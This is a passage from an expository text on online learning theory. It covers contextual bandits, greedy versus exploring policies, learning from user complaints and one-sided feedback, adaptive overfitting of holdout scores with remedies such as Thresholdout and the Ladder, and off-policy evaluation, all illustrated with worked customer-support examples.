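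Researchers call the general problem a contextual bandit. In each round the learner sees a context, such as a ticket or a customer's history, chooses an action, and observes only that action's reward. Classification with bandit feedback is a special case. According to *PAC Learning with Query Feedback* (2026), Kakade and colleagues introduced this case to online learning in 2008, together with the Banditron, a version of the multiclass perceptron for bandit feedback. They conjectured that regret of order √T was possible for linear rules with a margin. Daniely and Halbertal confirmed this up to a factor of √(log T), but their algorithm may be too slow to use.

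*A Contextual Bandit Bake-off* (Bietti, Agarwal and Langford, 2018) compares practical methods on more than 500 labelled datasets. It simulates bandit feedback by hiding the loss of every action except the one the method chose. The greedy method always picks the action it rates highest. ε-greedy usually does the same, but otherwise picks an action uniformly at random. RegCB computes a range of plausible losses for each action and picks the one whose range has the lowest minimum, so it favours actions that look good or whose losses are uncertain.

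RegCB did best overall, and the greedy method came a close second. Bietti and colleagues compared the methods on 330 datasets they had not used for choosing settings. One method's margin over another is the number of datasets where it was significantly better minus the number where it was significantly worse. With their preferred way of encoding losses, greedy's margin over ε-greedy was 54 and RegCB's margin over greedy was seven. With the other encoding, RegCB's margin over greedy was 64.

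The comparison has limits as evidence against exploration. Of the 525 multiclass datasets, 404 have only two labels, so learning whether a guess was right also reveals the correct label. Greedy still beat ε-greedy by a margin of seven on the 36 test datasets with at least 10 actions. But when Bietti and colleagues tuned every method separately for each dataset, Cover-NU, which explores only among actions favoured by a varied set of good policies, beat greedy by a margin of 93. They also shuffled the data, so none of the results cover customers whose needs change over time.

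### Serving an answer the system rates lower

Exploration can leave particular people worse off. In the example with 10 replies, Exp3 picks a reply uniformly at random for about 1,160 of the 100,000 customers. About a tenth of them get the current favourite anyway, so more than 1,000 get another reply only because of the draw. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, note that this burdens the current user mainly for the benefit of later ones, which people may consider unfair. Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, note that it may be unethical for a doctor to choose a treatment other than the one that looks best for the patient. Some exploratory choices also cause harm that later learning cannot reverse.

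A system that never explores can lose more successes than one that does, with the loss spread over all customers. Suppose reply A works for 60% of customers and reply B for 50%, and a greedy system tries each once before it starts. With probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%, A fails its trial and B succeeds. A's average is then 0 and B's can never fall to 0, so the system sends B forever. Over 100,000 customers, this loses 10,000 successes when it happens, so the average loss is at least 2,000. With two replies, Exp3's average loss is at most about 527. With 10 million customers, the greedy system loses at least 200,000 successes on average, and Exp3 at most about 5,270.

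Slivkins and colleagues show that, for problems with finitely many possible reward patterns, a greedy system can get stuck like this exactly when there is a decoy. A decoy is a possible reward pattern in which an action that is actually inferior keeps its true average reward but is the best choice. In the example, the decoy is a world in which B works for 50% of customers and A for only 40%. Sending B gives the same results in both worlds, so a system that sends only B never finds out which one it is in. If the company knew that the two success rates added up to 110%, it could work out A's 60% from B's 50%, and the greedy system would work. When a decoy exists, the probability of getting stuck is positive, though it may be very small.

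### When variety among users is enough

Differences between users can lead a greedy system to try all its actions without deliberate exploration. Suppose the company describes each customer by a list of numbers, such as the length of the message and the age of the account, and each reply's expected reward is a weighted sum of those numbers. With two replies to choose from, a greedy system sends one to customers on one side of a flat boundary and the other to everyone else. If the customers on each side still differ in every respect, the system keeps getting informative data about both replies and corrects its estimates.

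Bastani and colleagues call this condition covariate diversity. It requires that, for every boundary through the origin, the customers on each side vary in every direction by at least some fixed amount. They prove that under this condition greedy's regret grows only as log T, the best possible rate, if there are two actions, customers are drawn independently, and few customers are very close to the true boundary. With three or more actions, greedy succeeds only with some probability, because the system may estimate that an action is best for nobody and stop collecting data on it.

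The Greedy-First algorithm starts without exploration and checks whether the data on each action are varied enough for the estimates to converge at the expected rate. If an action fails the check, the algorithm switches to a standard exploring method. A company using the algorithm could instead drop the action at that point.

The form of the reward matters as much as the variety of users. When rewards are weighted sums, a result for one customer helps predict results for all the others. If the company can assume only that similar customers respond similarly, a result is informative mostly about close neighbours. Slivkins and colleagues find that greedy fails on almost all problems in that case. Li, de Queiroz Casanova and colleagues (2026), in *RIE-Greedy*, add that companies will struggle to check whether their users are varied enough, and that natural exploration may fail when users' behaviour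 changes over time.

Li and colleagues, some of whom work at the marketing-software company Braze, identify another source of exploration in systems that regularly retrain their models. Developers often stop training when the model no longer improves on a randomly chosen part of the data. The random choice affects when training stops, and so sometimes affects which action the model rates highest. Li and colleagues show that, in a simple case with two actions and no contexts, this way of choosing actions is equivalent to Thompson sampling, an established method that chooses each action with the probability that it is the best one. Their approach also performed well in simulations based on business data, including some where rewards changed.

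A similar effect can occur when a system has to stay close to an existing policy that already gives varied answers, as developers often require when they train language models on human feedback. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) proves that if the penalty for departing from that policy is strong enough, the policy's randomness provides all the exploration the learner needs. The penalty also means that users still receive some answers the system rates lower. As the penalty weakens, the system gives its highest-rated answers more often, and deliberate exploration can again give a better guarantee.

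## Errors that users report and errors nobody sees

In the models so far, the learner receives feedback after every prediction. Most deployed products get far less. A company releases software, thousands of customers use it without comment, one eventually complains about an error, and engineers release a corrected version. The difficulty of learning is then the number of versions the company must release before the complaints stop. This number depends heavily on which errors people report.

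### A complaint about the version in use

Angluin's model of learning from equivalence queries is a simple version of this cycle. Braverman and colleagues treat the submitted hypothesis as the deployed model and the counterexample as a user's complaint. A model can be accepted while it still makes errors, as long as nobody objects to them.

Complaints depend on the learner, unlike the inputs from an oblivious adversary, because users report errors made by the version in use. A different version might have drawn different complaints.

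In the earlier class of 1,024 fraud rules, each rule flags one ticket type. Suppose type 400 is the fraudulent one and the company deploys the rule that flags type 17. This version makes two errors, flagging type 17 and missing type 400. In the worst case, users report only the wrongly flagged type, so each complaint eliminates a single rule, and the company may have to withdraw n − 1 = 1,023 versions before only the right rule is left. If each complaint is equally likely to concern either error, half of all complaints reveal the fraudulent type, and the company withdraws at most two versions on average, however many ticket types there are.

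A version that flags nothing would avoid the problem, because users could only complain about the missed fraud. But that version isn't in H, and Braverman and colleagues require a proper learner, which deploys only members of H. They require this partly because engineers usually update a model by changing the parameters of a fixed architecture, and partly because a vote among hypotheses can produce nonsense. Suppose the software ranks three tickets by urgency, and the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB all fit the complaints so far. Two of the three put A before B, two put B before C, and two put C before A, so a majority vote on each pair doesn't produce a ranking.

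### Symmetric complaints

Braverman and colleagues define a class of complaint processes that is milder than the worst case but broader than random complaints. Let CE(h, c) be the probability distribution of the complaint when h is deployed and c is the right hypothesis. The process is symmetric if, after any history of earlier versions,

CE(h, c) = CE(c, h).

Complaints are symmetric if they depend on where the two hypotheses disagree but not on which of them is deployed. Random complaints are symmetric, and so are the reports of a tester who works through a fixed checklist and reports the first failure. The worst-case complaints in the fraud example are not symmetric, because the complainant reports type 17 when the company flags 17 and the correct answer is 400, but reports type 400 when the company flags 400 and the correct answer is 17.

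When complaints are symmetric and include the correct label, a learner needs at most 2L + 1 versions on average, where L is the Littlestone dimension of H:

1. Let V be the set of hypotheses that fit all complaints so far, and let d be its dimension. Suppose the next complaint concerns an input x, on which the deployed h and the right c disagree.
2. As in the proof for the Standard Optimal Algorithm, the members of V that agree with h on x and those that agree with c on x cannot both have dimension d.
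3. So if a complaint leaves the dimension at d when h is deployed and c is right, the same complaint would lower it if c were deployed and h were right. By symmetry, both cases have the same distribution of complaints. Their probabilities of no progress therefore add up to at most 1.
4. If an adversary draws c from some distribution over V, the learner can draw h from the same one, and the probability of no progress is at most 1/2. By the minimax theorem, some distribution for h guarantees this for every c.
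5. Each drop in dimension therefore takes at most two versions on average. After at most L drops, one hypothesis is left, and the learner deploys it.

For the fraud rules, L = 1 and the bound is three versions, of which the company withdraws two and keeps one. For every finite class, some symmetric process forces at least L/2 versions on average, so the number is always of order L.

If users only flag an error without giving the right answer, the number of versions is at most of order L k log k. For some classes, including the remainder rules from Long's lower bound, no learner can improve on that order. In the prediction game, a randomized learner avoids the logarithm by using the confirmation it gets when a guess is correct, but a system that receives only complaints gets no such confirmation.

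These results hold when H is finite and the learner knows how complaints arise. Suppose complaints come from random traffic, and ticket type n makes up a share 1/2^n of it. If the company flags type 17 and the fraudulent type is 40, nearly every complaint will concern type 17, because type 40 is about eight million times rarer. If there are finitely many types, the company can start by flagging the rarest, so that a complaint is more likely to concern the missed fraud. This strategy fails with infinitely many types because none is the rarest, and an adversary can make the process arbitrarily long by choosing a rare enough fraudulent type. Braverman and colleagues leave open what a learner can do if it has only samples of the traffic.

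Symmetry also rules out people who report errors only when it serves their interests. Customers have a reason to complain when a fraud rule holds up their orders, but fraudsters have no reason to report that theirs went through. If nobody else notices the missed fraud, the company hears only about wrongly flagged types and may again have to withdraw 1,023 versions. The reports in this example are all true. False reports are a separate problem because the model assumes that each complaint concerns a real error.

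### Filters that hide their own mistakes

Sometimes the software's decision prevents anyone from noticing the error. If a spam filter blocks a genuine message, the recipient never sees it and cannot complain. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) gives a second example, in which a court keeps someone in prison because an algorithm predicts another crime, and nobody finds out whether the prediction was right.

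Helmbold, Littlestone and Long named this problem apple tasting. A learner inspects apples one by one and either tastes or discards each. Tasting a rotten apple is a mistake, and so is discarding a good one, but the learner finds out whether an apple was good only by tasting it. This feedback is weaker than bandit feedback, because one of the two predictions brings no feedback.

Suppose an unlimited number of unknown senders may write to a company, and all send junk except one, whose messages are all genuine. Each candidate rule lets one sender through and blocks the rest. Under full information, a filter that blocks everything until it learns of a genuine message makes one mistake. With one-sided feedback, the same filter never learns that it has blocked a genuine message, so if the genuine sender writes 10,000 times, it makes 10,000 mistakes. A filter that instead lets every new sender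 through once makes 10,000 mistakes if 10,000 different junk senders write.

A compromise is to block each sender 100 times and then let one message through as a test. The filter blocks at most 100 genuine messages before it finds the right sender. Each junk message it lets through follows 100 blocked ones, so it lets through at most 100 junk messages in 10,000. It therefore makes at most about 200 mistakes, or 2√T for T messages.

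Helmbold, Littlestone and Long found a general method that uses randomness. It starts from a deterministic learner that, under full information, would let through at most M₊ junk messages and block at most M₋ genuine ones. Whenever this learner would block a message, the filter lets it through anyway with probability p = √(M₋/T). The learner updates only on messages that get through. Raman and colleagues restate the proof, which counts three kinds of mistake:

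- The learner itself lets through at most M₊ junk messages.
- The random tests let through at most pT = √(TM₋) more on average.
- Each time the learner wants to block a genuine message, the filter reveals the error with probability p. After M₋ such discoveries the learner makes no more errors of this kind. The filter therefore blocks at most M₋(1/p − 1) genuine messages on average, which is less than √(TM₋).

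The total is at most M₊ + 2√(TM₋). In the example with one genuine sender, M₊ = 0 and M₋ = 1. For 10,000 messages, the filter then lets through 1% of the mail it would otherwise block, and the expected number of mistakes is at most 200. For a million messages, it lets through 0.1%, and the expected number is at most 2,000.

No filter can avoid such tests and still keep its mistakes low. An adversary can send 100 messages from each of up to 100 senders in turn. If the filter has at least an even chance of letting through one or more of a sender's messages, the adversary makes that sender a junk sender, which causes at least half a mistake on average. Otherwise, the adversary makes the sender the genuine one, and the filter has at least an even chance of blocking all 100 messages, which causes at least 50 mistakes on average. If the filter tests every sender, the mistakes from the 100 junk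 senders also add up to at least 50 on average.

### Three growth rates

Raman and colleagues show that the number of mistakes in apple tasting can grow in only three ways when some rule in H is perfect. The rate depends on how long an adversary can keep presenting messages that might be genuine but turn out to be junk. A sequence of messages forms a chain if some rule calls all of them junk and, for each message, some rule calls it genuine and all earlier ones junk. If no chain is longer than D, a filter can make at most D mistakes by letting through every message that at least one rule consistent with the feedback so far calls genuine. This filter never blocks a genuine message, and the junk messages it lets through form a chain.

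| Growth of mistakes | Condition | Example | Best worst-case average for 10,000 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Chains have a maximum length | Exactly one sender sends junk | At most 1 |
| About √T | Chains can have any length, but L is finite | Exactly one of unlimited senders is genuine | 50 to 200 |
| Linear in T | L is infinite | A message is junk if its score, on a continuous scale, is above an unknown cutoff | 5,000 |

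Under full information, only the constant and linear rates occur. Every finite class has the constant rate, but the constant can be large. With 1,024 possible senders, one of them genuine, the longest chain has 1,023 messages, so the bound of 200 from random tests is much better for 10,000 messages.

Raman and colleagues left open whether a deterministic learner can always keep its number of mistakes sublinear when L is finite. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026) reports that Chase and Mehalel have since found a gap of √(log T) between deterministic and randomized learners.

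One-sided feedback adds much less difficulty when no rule is perfect, because regret then grows at least as fast as √T in the worst case, even with full information. With N rules, Raman and colleagues' learner has a regret of at most 3√(T ln N). For 1,024 rules and 100,000 messages, this bound is about 2,500, compared with 589 for Hedge with full information.

Devale and colleagues study a learner that can choose the order of the items, as a company does when it decides which applicants to interview. The number of mistakes can then follow four rates: constant, growing but at most logarithmic, about √n for n items, and linear. In the cutoff problem, applicants are suitable exactly when their test score is above an unknown cutoff, so the company can interview from the highest score downward and stop at the first unsuitable person, making only one mistake. Choosing the order doesn't help much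 in the example with one genuine sender, where the rate is still about √n, up to logarithmic factors.

Similar hidden errors occur when software offers several options. *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) gives the example of a messaging app that suggests a set of emojis. If the set lacks the emoji the user wants, the user picks another and the app can detect the error. If the set includes an emoji that is never appropriate in that context, the user ignores it and the error goes undetected. Kosoy counts both as mistakes and finds the same three growth rates as in apple tasting, up to logarithmic factors. The two settings are related, since any apple-tasting problem translates into one of this kind with the same mistake bound.

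### Learning from one correct answer

A customer's question often has several good answers. Suppose each rule in H now gives a set of acceptable replies for every ticket. The software sends a reply and then receives one that a staff member wrote for the same ticket. The staff member's reply is acceptable, but nobody reports whether the software's was. If the two replies differ, the software cannot determine whether it made a mistake.

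Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, show that a learner can still make at most log2 |H| mistakes if some rule in H is right about every ticket. This equals halving's bound under full information. Their method works as follows:

1. Give every rule a weight of 1, and send the reply that has the greatest total weight of rules accepting it.
2. When the staff reply arrives, set the weight of every rule that rejects it to zero.
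3. Double the weight of every rule that accepts the staff reply but rejects the one the software sent. Leave the other weights unchanged.
4. The total weight never rises. The software's reply had at least as much support as the staff reply, so the rules that accept only the software's reply, which drop to zero, weigh at least as much as the rules that double.
5. The right rule never drops to zero, and its weight doubles whenever the software makes a mistake, even though the software doesn't know it has made one. After M mistakes, 2^M ≤ |H|, so M ≤ log2 |H|.

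The doubling is essential. Suppose that in each round only the right rule rejects reply A, and only two wrong rules, a different two each time, reject reply B. A simple majority vote wrongly picks A. The staff member then shows B, which eliminates only the two rules that reject it, so a class of 1,024 rules allows 511 such mistakes. With doubling, the right rule has a weight of 4 after two mistakes and outweighs the two rules that reject B, so the software sends B and makes no more mistakes.

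Joshi and colleagues also show that maximum likelihood can fail here. This method, the usual way to fine-tune language models on example answers, selects the model that makes those answers most probable. Suppose one rule accepts only a refund, another accepts a refund or a voucher, and staff always give refunds. Both rules fit the examples, so a model that reproduces them perfectly may still offer vouchers on new tickets. The doubling method sends a refund, which both rules accept. *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* (2026) derives mistake bounds for text generation in the doubling method's setting.

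### When the rules are wrong about what is acceptable

The bound of log2 |H| requires a rule that correctly identifies acceptable replies. If such a rule exists and the tickets are a random sample, Joshi and colleagues' learner does nearly as well as the staff, even when some of the staff's replies are poor. If no such rule exists, unreported mistakes can make learning impossible.

Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David (2026), in *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers*, prove this with three rules. One ticket keeps arriving, with three possible replies: refund, replacement and voucher. Each rule accepts a different pair of them. Staff show one of the three at random each time, so their replies contain no useful information. An adversary can work out which reply the software will send most often, say the voucher, and then choose what is acceptable:

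- When staff show a refund or a replacement, both of those are acceptable and a voucher is not.
- When staff show a voucher, only a voucher is acceptable.

Over 9,000 tickets, the rule that accepts refunds and replacements is wrong about 3,000 times. The software sends vouchers at least a third of the time. If it sends them exactly a third of the time, it makes about 4,000 mistakes, and sending more would add to that number. Its regret over T tickets is therefore at least T/9.

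If the software is also told whether each of its replies was acceptable, it can learn that vouchers usually fail. Pour and colleagues show that, with this extra bit, a learner can keep its regret to roughly √T for any class with a finite mistake bound under the same feedback. If staff reveal the whole set of acceptable replies, the expected regret for these three rules is at most log2 3, or about 1.6 mistakes, however many tickets arrive. When H is finite and contains a perfect rule, all three kinds of feedback allow a bound of at most log2 |H|, so the difference between them is far greater when no rule is perfect.

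*Partial Feedback Online Learning* studies a related model in which each rule names a single reply to a ticket, and the acceptable replies are those named by a fixed but unknown group of rules. Any finite class of rules can then be learned from one shown reply per ticket. For 10 rules, a first bound in the paper is 637 mistakes. Joshi and colleagues' method makes at most nine mistakes if it treats each of the 1,023 possible groups as a rule with several acceptable replies.

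Without a fixed group, software can fail to learn even when it has only two rules to choose from. In an example from Pour and colleagues, one rule is to always reply A and the other is to always reply B, and one of those replies is acceptable to every customer. Each customer also accepts one of 98 other replies, chosen at random, and staff always show the software that one. The software therefore gets no evidence about whether A or B is the right reply, and its expected error rate is at least half, although one of the two rules is never wrong.

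### When one bit is worth more than a correct answer

If each input has one right label, seeing that label is always at least as informative as being told "right" or "wrong", but this is not necessarily so when several labels are right. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of feedback for learners that train on a random sample and then answer new inputs from the same source.

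In one of their examples, restated here for support tickets, the learner can reply with an apology, a refund or a replacement. Under every rule but one, an apology is always acceptable, and so is either a refund or a replacement. Which of those two is acceptable can vary from ticket to ticket in any pattern. Under the remaining rule, refunds and replacements are always acceptable and apologies never are. A learner that can test one reply sends an apology. If the apology is acceptable, the learner keeps apologizing, and if not, it sends refunds from then on. Either way, it makes no further mistakes.

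A learner that only sees staff replies may never see an apology. It then can't tell whether apologies are acceptable, and the pattern of refunds and replacements on past tickets doesn't help with new ones. With unlimited ticket types, no sample is large enough. This doesn't contradict the bound of log2 |H|, because the class is infinite. With 1,000 ticket types, there are 2^1,000 + 1 rules and the bound is 1,000 mistakes, one for each type.

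Hanneke and colleagues identify exactly when shown answers are enough for learning, assuming a finite set of labels and at most ℓ correct labels per input. The intersection of a group of rules accepts only the labels that every rule in the group accepts. A class is learnable from shown answers if and only if the class of all intersections of up to ℓ + 1 of its rules is learnable when the learner sees the full set of accepted labels for each input. In the example, the intersection of the exceptional rule with one of the others is an arbitrary pattern of refunds and replacements, which no learner can predict on new tickets.

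Even when this condition holds, learning from shown answers can take many more examples than learning from full sets. The number of examples needed to reach an error rate of ε grows roughly as 1/ε with full sets, but can grow as 1/ε^ℓ with shown answers. If each ticket has two acceptable replies (ℓ = 2), halving the error rate can therefore take four times as many examples instead of twice as many.

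## What a test score means when the tested data also train the model

Companies usually measure a frozen model's accuracy by its score on a holdout set. That score comes with a precise guarantee, but the guarantee fails once the test items influence the model, as they do by design in online learning.

### What a holdout score guarantees

Suppose a developer freezes a ticket router and runs it on n labelled tickets, drawn independently from the traffic it will serve. If those tickets had no influence on the router, Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the measured accuracy can stray from the true one:

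P(|measured accuracy − true accuracy| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2ε²n).

With n = 1,000, the right-hand side equals 5% when ε = √(ln 40 / 2,000), or about 0.043. A router that scores 90% therefore has a true accuracy between 85.7% and 94.3%, with 95% confidence. This margin doesn't depend on the model's size or how the developer trained it. A developer who only wants to rule out a true accuracy far below the score can use the one-sided version in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026), which gives a margin of 3.9 points. The same paper notes that holding out test data usually leaves less for training, which is a drawback when data are scarce, as they often are in safety work.

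If a developer chooses all the models before testing them on the same items, the margin of error that covers every score at once grows very slowly with the number of models. For k models and n test items, the chance that at least one score is off by more than ε is at most 2k e^(−2ε²n). The margin is 7.0 points for 400 models and 9.4 points for a million.

### Learning 1,000 coin flips from 400 scores

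The margin can be badly wrong if a developer uses earlier scores to build the next model. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that does this without looking at any inputs or labels. In the following version, the test set has 1,000 items whose labels, 0 or 1, are coin flips, so every model's true accuracy is 50%.

1. The attacker generates 400 random lists of 1,000 answers and submits each for a score.
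2. A random list scores 50% on average, with a standard deviation of √(0.25/1,000), or 1.58 points. The average distance from 50%, in either direction, is √(2/π) times that, or 1.26 points.
3. The attacker reverses every answer in each list that scored below 50%. A list that scored 48% now scores 52%. The 400 lists now score 51.26% on average.
4. For each item, the attacker takes a majority vote of the 400 lists. Each vote is right with probability 0.5126, so the expected number of right votes is about 205, with a standard deviation of 10.
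5. The majority is right when more than 200 votes are. That threshold is 0.505 standard deviations below the expected number, and a normal variable exceeds such a threshold with probability 69%.

The majority vote therefore scores about 69% on the test set but is right half the time on new items, because the scores alone revealed enough about the test labels to fit the model to them.

With k lists and n items, the expected score is Φ(√(2k/(πn))), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With 4,000 lists, the score on the same 1,000 items would be about 94%. Blum and Hardt's version discards the lists that score below half instead of reversing them, which would give about 64% with 400 lists.

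The attack combines weak evidence from all 400 lists. Submitting just the best list would score about 54.7%, within the 7-point margin for models chosen in advance.

Rounding the scores doesn't help much. Blum and Hardt show that their attack still works if the reported scores are off by as much as 1/√n, which is 3.2 points here. The version above needs only one bit per score, whether it was above half. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, show that if everything a developer has learned about the test set fits in b bits, the developer can have arrived at no more than 2^b different models, and the margin for 2^b models chosen in advance still applies. For 1,000 items, ten bits give a margin of 7.3 points, while 400 bits give a useless 37.

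### Three ways to keep the scores honest

The simplest fix is to use new test items for every model. To keep all 400 scores within 4.3 points of their true values with 95% confidence, a company needs about 2,600 items if it chose the models in advance. If each model depends on earlier scores, the company needs 2,600 new items for each one, or more than a million in total. Competition organizers often compromise by keeping one untouched set for the final ranking, which protects the final scores but leaves the public ones inflated.

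Dwork and colleagues designed a cheaper method called Thresholdout, which lets a developer query the same holdout set many times. The developer has free access to a training set but can reach the holdout set only through the following procedure:

1. The developer submits a model, and the procedure computes its accuracy on both sets.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, to which the procedure adds some random noise, it returns the training accuracy.
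3. Otherwise, it returns the holdout accuracy plus noise and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

Suppose the training and holdout sets each have 10,000 items and the threshold is 4 points. A random list's scores on the two sets typically differ by less than one point, so an attacker who submits 400 random lists almost always gets back the training score, which contains no information about the holdout labels. Voting raises the training score to about 56%, but the holdout score stays near 50%. This difference exceeds the threshold, so the procedure reports roughly 50%.

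The noise makes the procedure differentially private, meaning that replacing any one holdout item would barely change the probability of any answer. A developer who sees only these answers cannot fit a model closely to individual holdout items. The number of queries can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as the number of models that overfit the training set stays below roughly the square of that size.

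*Guilt Free Data Reuse*, an overview by Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, describes the same group's experiments with Thresholdout. In the first, an analyst had 10,000 training items and 10,000 holdout items, each with 10,000 attributes unrelated to the label. The analyst selected attributes that seemed to predict the label in both sets and combined them in a vote. With 500 attributes, an ordinary holdout set gave an accuracy of over 63%, when the true accuracy was 50%. Thresholdout prevented this overestimate, though its answers could be off by 4 percentage points. In the second experiment, 20 of the attributes were informative, and the analyst still found a good classifier. Both experiments used looser settings than the proof requires, so the formal guarantee did not cover them.

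Blum and Hardt's Ladder is a rule for public leaderboards, where each participant mainly wants to know their best result so far. It publishes a new score only if the submission beats the participant's previous best by a margin η, and otherwise repeats the previous best. Accuracy can rise by η at most about 1/η times, so even a long series of submissions reveals few bits about the test data. Under the coin-flip attack, each new best score makes the next one less likely, so the number of new bests grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions.

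With k submissions and n test items, the Ladder's worst-case error is of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), so halving it takes roughly eight times as much data, compared with four times for a single model chosen in advance. For 400 submissions, the bound in Blum and Hardt's proof is about 34 points with 1,000 test items and 3.5 points with a million. The error was much smaller in their simulated attack, and when they applied a version of the Ladder to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition, the ranking hardly changed. However, participants get no feedback on small improvements, and they can get around the rule by opening more accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the data needed for a given accuracy grow in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds.

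### How much reuse matters in practice

Measurements of ordinary reuse have found much less damage than the attack suggests is possible. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, examined 120 Kaggle competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. Participants could see their scores on a public part of the test set throughout, but their scores on a private part only at the end. Overfitting would have made the public scores higher than the private ones. The two agreed closely in most competitions, and any overfitting among the top submissions was typically less than one percentage point of accuracy. Most of the exceptions had very small test sets or a private part that differed systematically from the public one.

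In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) measured how much choosing settings on the test set raises the test score. They trained 36,000 models on five image and language benchmarks. For each of eight model designs per benchmark, they tried 30 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, and compared the combination that did best on the test set with the one that did best on separate validation data. Choosing on the test set raised the test score by an average of 0.08 to 2.81 points, depending on the design and benchmark. In 35 of the 40 design-benchmark pairs, the increase was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs.

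How the models compared depended on whether they all had the same access to the test set. When only one design was tuned on it, that design overtook at least one other in 18 of the 40 cases. When all the designs were tuned on it, one overtook another in two cases, both between designs that were practically tied.

*Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) likewise found no overtuning, its term for this kind of overfitting, in about 60% of the automated searches it examined. This may be partly because developers often use the test set much as the Ladder does, checking only whether a new model clearly beats the old one. Having more possible labels also reduces overfitting, according to *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019).

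These results are reassuring for people who pick among a modest number of models. Fregonara and colleagues caution that random search is a weak test, because it doesn't use earlier scores to choose the next settings. A system that feeds every score back into training is closer to the coin-flip attack, and neither study measured such a system. With language models, the training data may also include material similar to the test. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, warns that a worse model may then outrank a better one because it had more preparation for the test, and suggests training all models on the same task data before comparing them.

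### Testing each item before learning from it

An online learner can train on all its data and still get a valid score if it predicts on each item before learning from it. *Beating the Holdout* (Blum, Kalai and Langford, 1999) calls this progressive validation. The score is the number of errors so far divided by the number of rounds.

A learner tested this way on the coin-flip labels has an expected score of 50%, however it uses earlier items, because it predicts each label before seeing it. If it then answered the same 1,000 items again, it could score 100% by recalling the labels.

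The ordinary holdout margin carries over to this score. Let e_t be the true error rate of the model in use in round t. Given everything that happened earlier, the chance of a mistake in round t is exactly e_t, so the difference between the actual result and e_t averages zero. A version of Hoeffding's inequality for such sequences shows that after T rounds

|observed error rate − average of e_1, …, e_T| ≤ √(ln(2/δ)/(2T))

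with probability at least 1 − δ. For 1,000 rounds and 95% confidence, the margin is again 4.3 points. The model may depend on all earlier results, because each item counts towards the score only once, before it has had any influence.

If the tickets are a random sample, a mistake bound limits the expected error rate before the first ticket arrives. The router with 1,024 rules makes at most 10 mistakes when staff record the right department. Over 1,000 random tickets, the error rates e_t therefore add up to at most 10 in expectation. If the company deploys the version from a randomly chosen round, that version's expected error rate is at most 10/1,000, or 1%. Under bandit feedback, the bound of 49 mistakes limits it to 4.9%. This is the simplest online-to-batch conversion, which turns a guarantee about a sequence into one about a single fixed model.

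A company may prefer a version with a good record of its own. If the full-information router changes its list only after mistakes, the bound stays at 10, and the router uses at most 11 versions in 1,000 rounds. It makes at least 990 correct predictions, so some version must be right 90 times in a row. A version with an error rate of ε has only a (1 − ε)^90 chance of being right 90 times in a row. Allowing for 11 versions, the company can be 95% confident that the first version with such a run has an error rate below 5.8%. With 10,000 tickets, it can wait for a run of 908, which lowers that limit to 0.6%.

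Both methods estimate how past models did on past traffic. If a learner had an error rate of 10% in its first 10,000 rounds and 2% in the next 10,000, its progressive score is 6%, although the current model is much better. It is more dangerous when the average hides a decline. If a router runs for 100,000 rounds with 5% errors and a bad update then raises the error rate to 50%, the running average is still below 5.5% after another 1,000 rounds. Averaging over only the last 1,000 rounds would show the change, but with a wider margin of error. Even that average doesn't measure how well an update that the company is about to release will do.

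A test score also depends on the order of the data. With a randomly shuffled holdout set, a model may be trained on June's tickets and tested on May's. *Online Machine Learning Techniques for Predicting Operator Performance* (2016) recommends scoring in order of arrival, which it calls the prequential approach, because shuffling hides changes in the right answers over time.

### Judging a new policy from old logs

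Progressive validation works under bandit feedback, since a learner needs only "right" or "wrong" to count its own mistakes. Scoring a different model is harder, because the log contains no result for answers the deployed system didn't give.

Inverse propensity weighting solves this for a system that randomized its choices and recorded the probabilities. It applies the same importance weighting that Exp3 uses during learning. Let a_t be the action the old system took for input x_t, p_t its probability and r_t the reward. The estimated average reward of a new policy π is

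(1/n) Σ_t r_t/p_t, summing only over the rounds in which π(x_t) = a_t.

Suppose a company sent each of 1,000 customers either reply A, with probability 0.8, or reply B, with probability 0.2. Half of the customers were new and half were long-standing.

| Customers | Reply | Times sent | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | A | 400 | 280 |
| New | B | 100 | 40 |
| Long-standing | A | 400 | 160 |
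| Long-standing | B | 100 | 50 |

The old system solved 530 problems, or 53%. The company is now considering sending A to new customers and B to long-standing ones. In the log, 500 rounds match this policy and 330 of them were successes, but that 66% rate is misleading because four-fifths of the matching customers are new. Weighting the successes gives 280/0.8 + 50/0.2 = 350 + 250 = 600 per 1,000 customers, or 60%.

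The estimate is noisier than one from a live test. Only a fifth of the traffic got B, so each success with B counts as five. This widens the 95% margin to about 7 points, compared with 3 points if the company had run the new policy on 1,000 customers.

The method fails if the old system never sent B to long-standing customers. No round then matches the new policy for that half of the customers, so the formula counts them all as failures and gives 35%, although the true figure could be anything from 35% to 85%. A tiny probability of sending B is hardly better. At 0.001, the company would probably have sent B to none of its 500 long-standing customers, and a single success would dominate the estimate, as with Exp3. Exploration therefore produces data for evaluating later policies as well as for learning.

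A log is also a test set, and a team can overfit to it. If the team searches through many policies and keeps adjusting the one with the best weighted score, that score becomes too high for the same reason as in the coin-flip attack. Small logging probabilities make this worse because they give large weights to a few lucky successes, which can then decide which policy looks best.

### When the model changes the data

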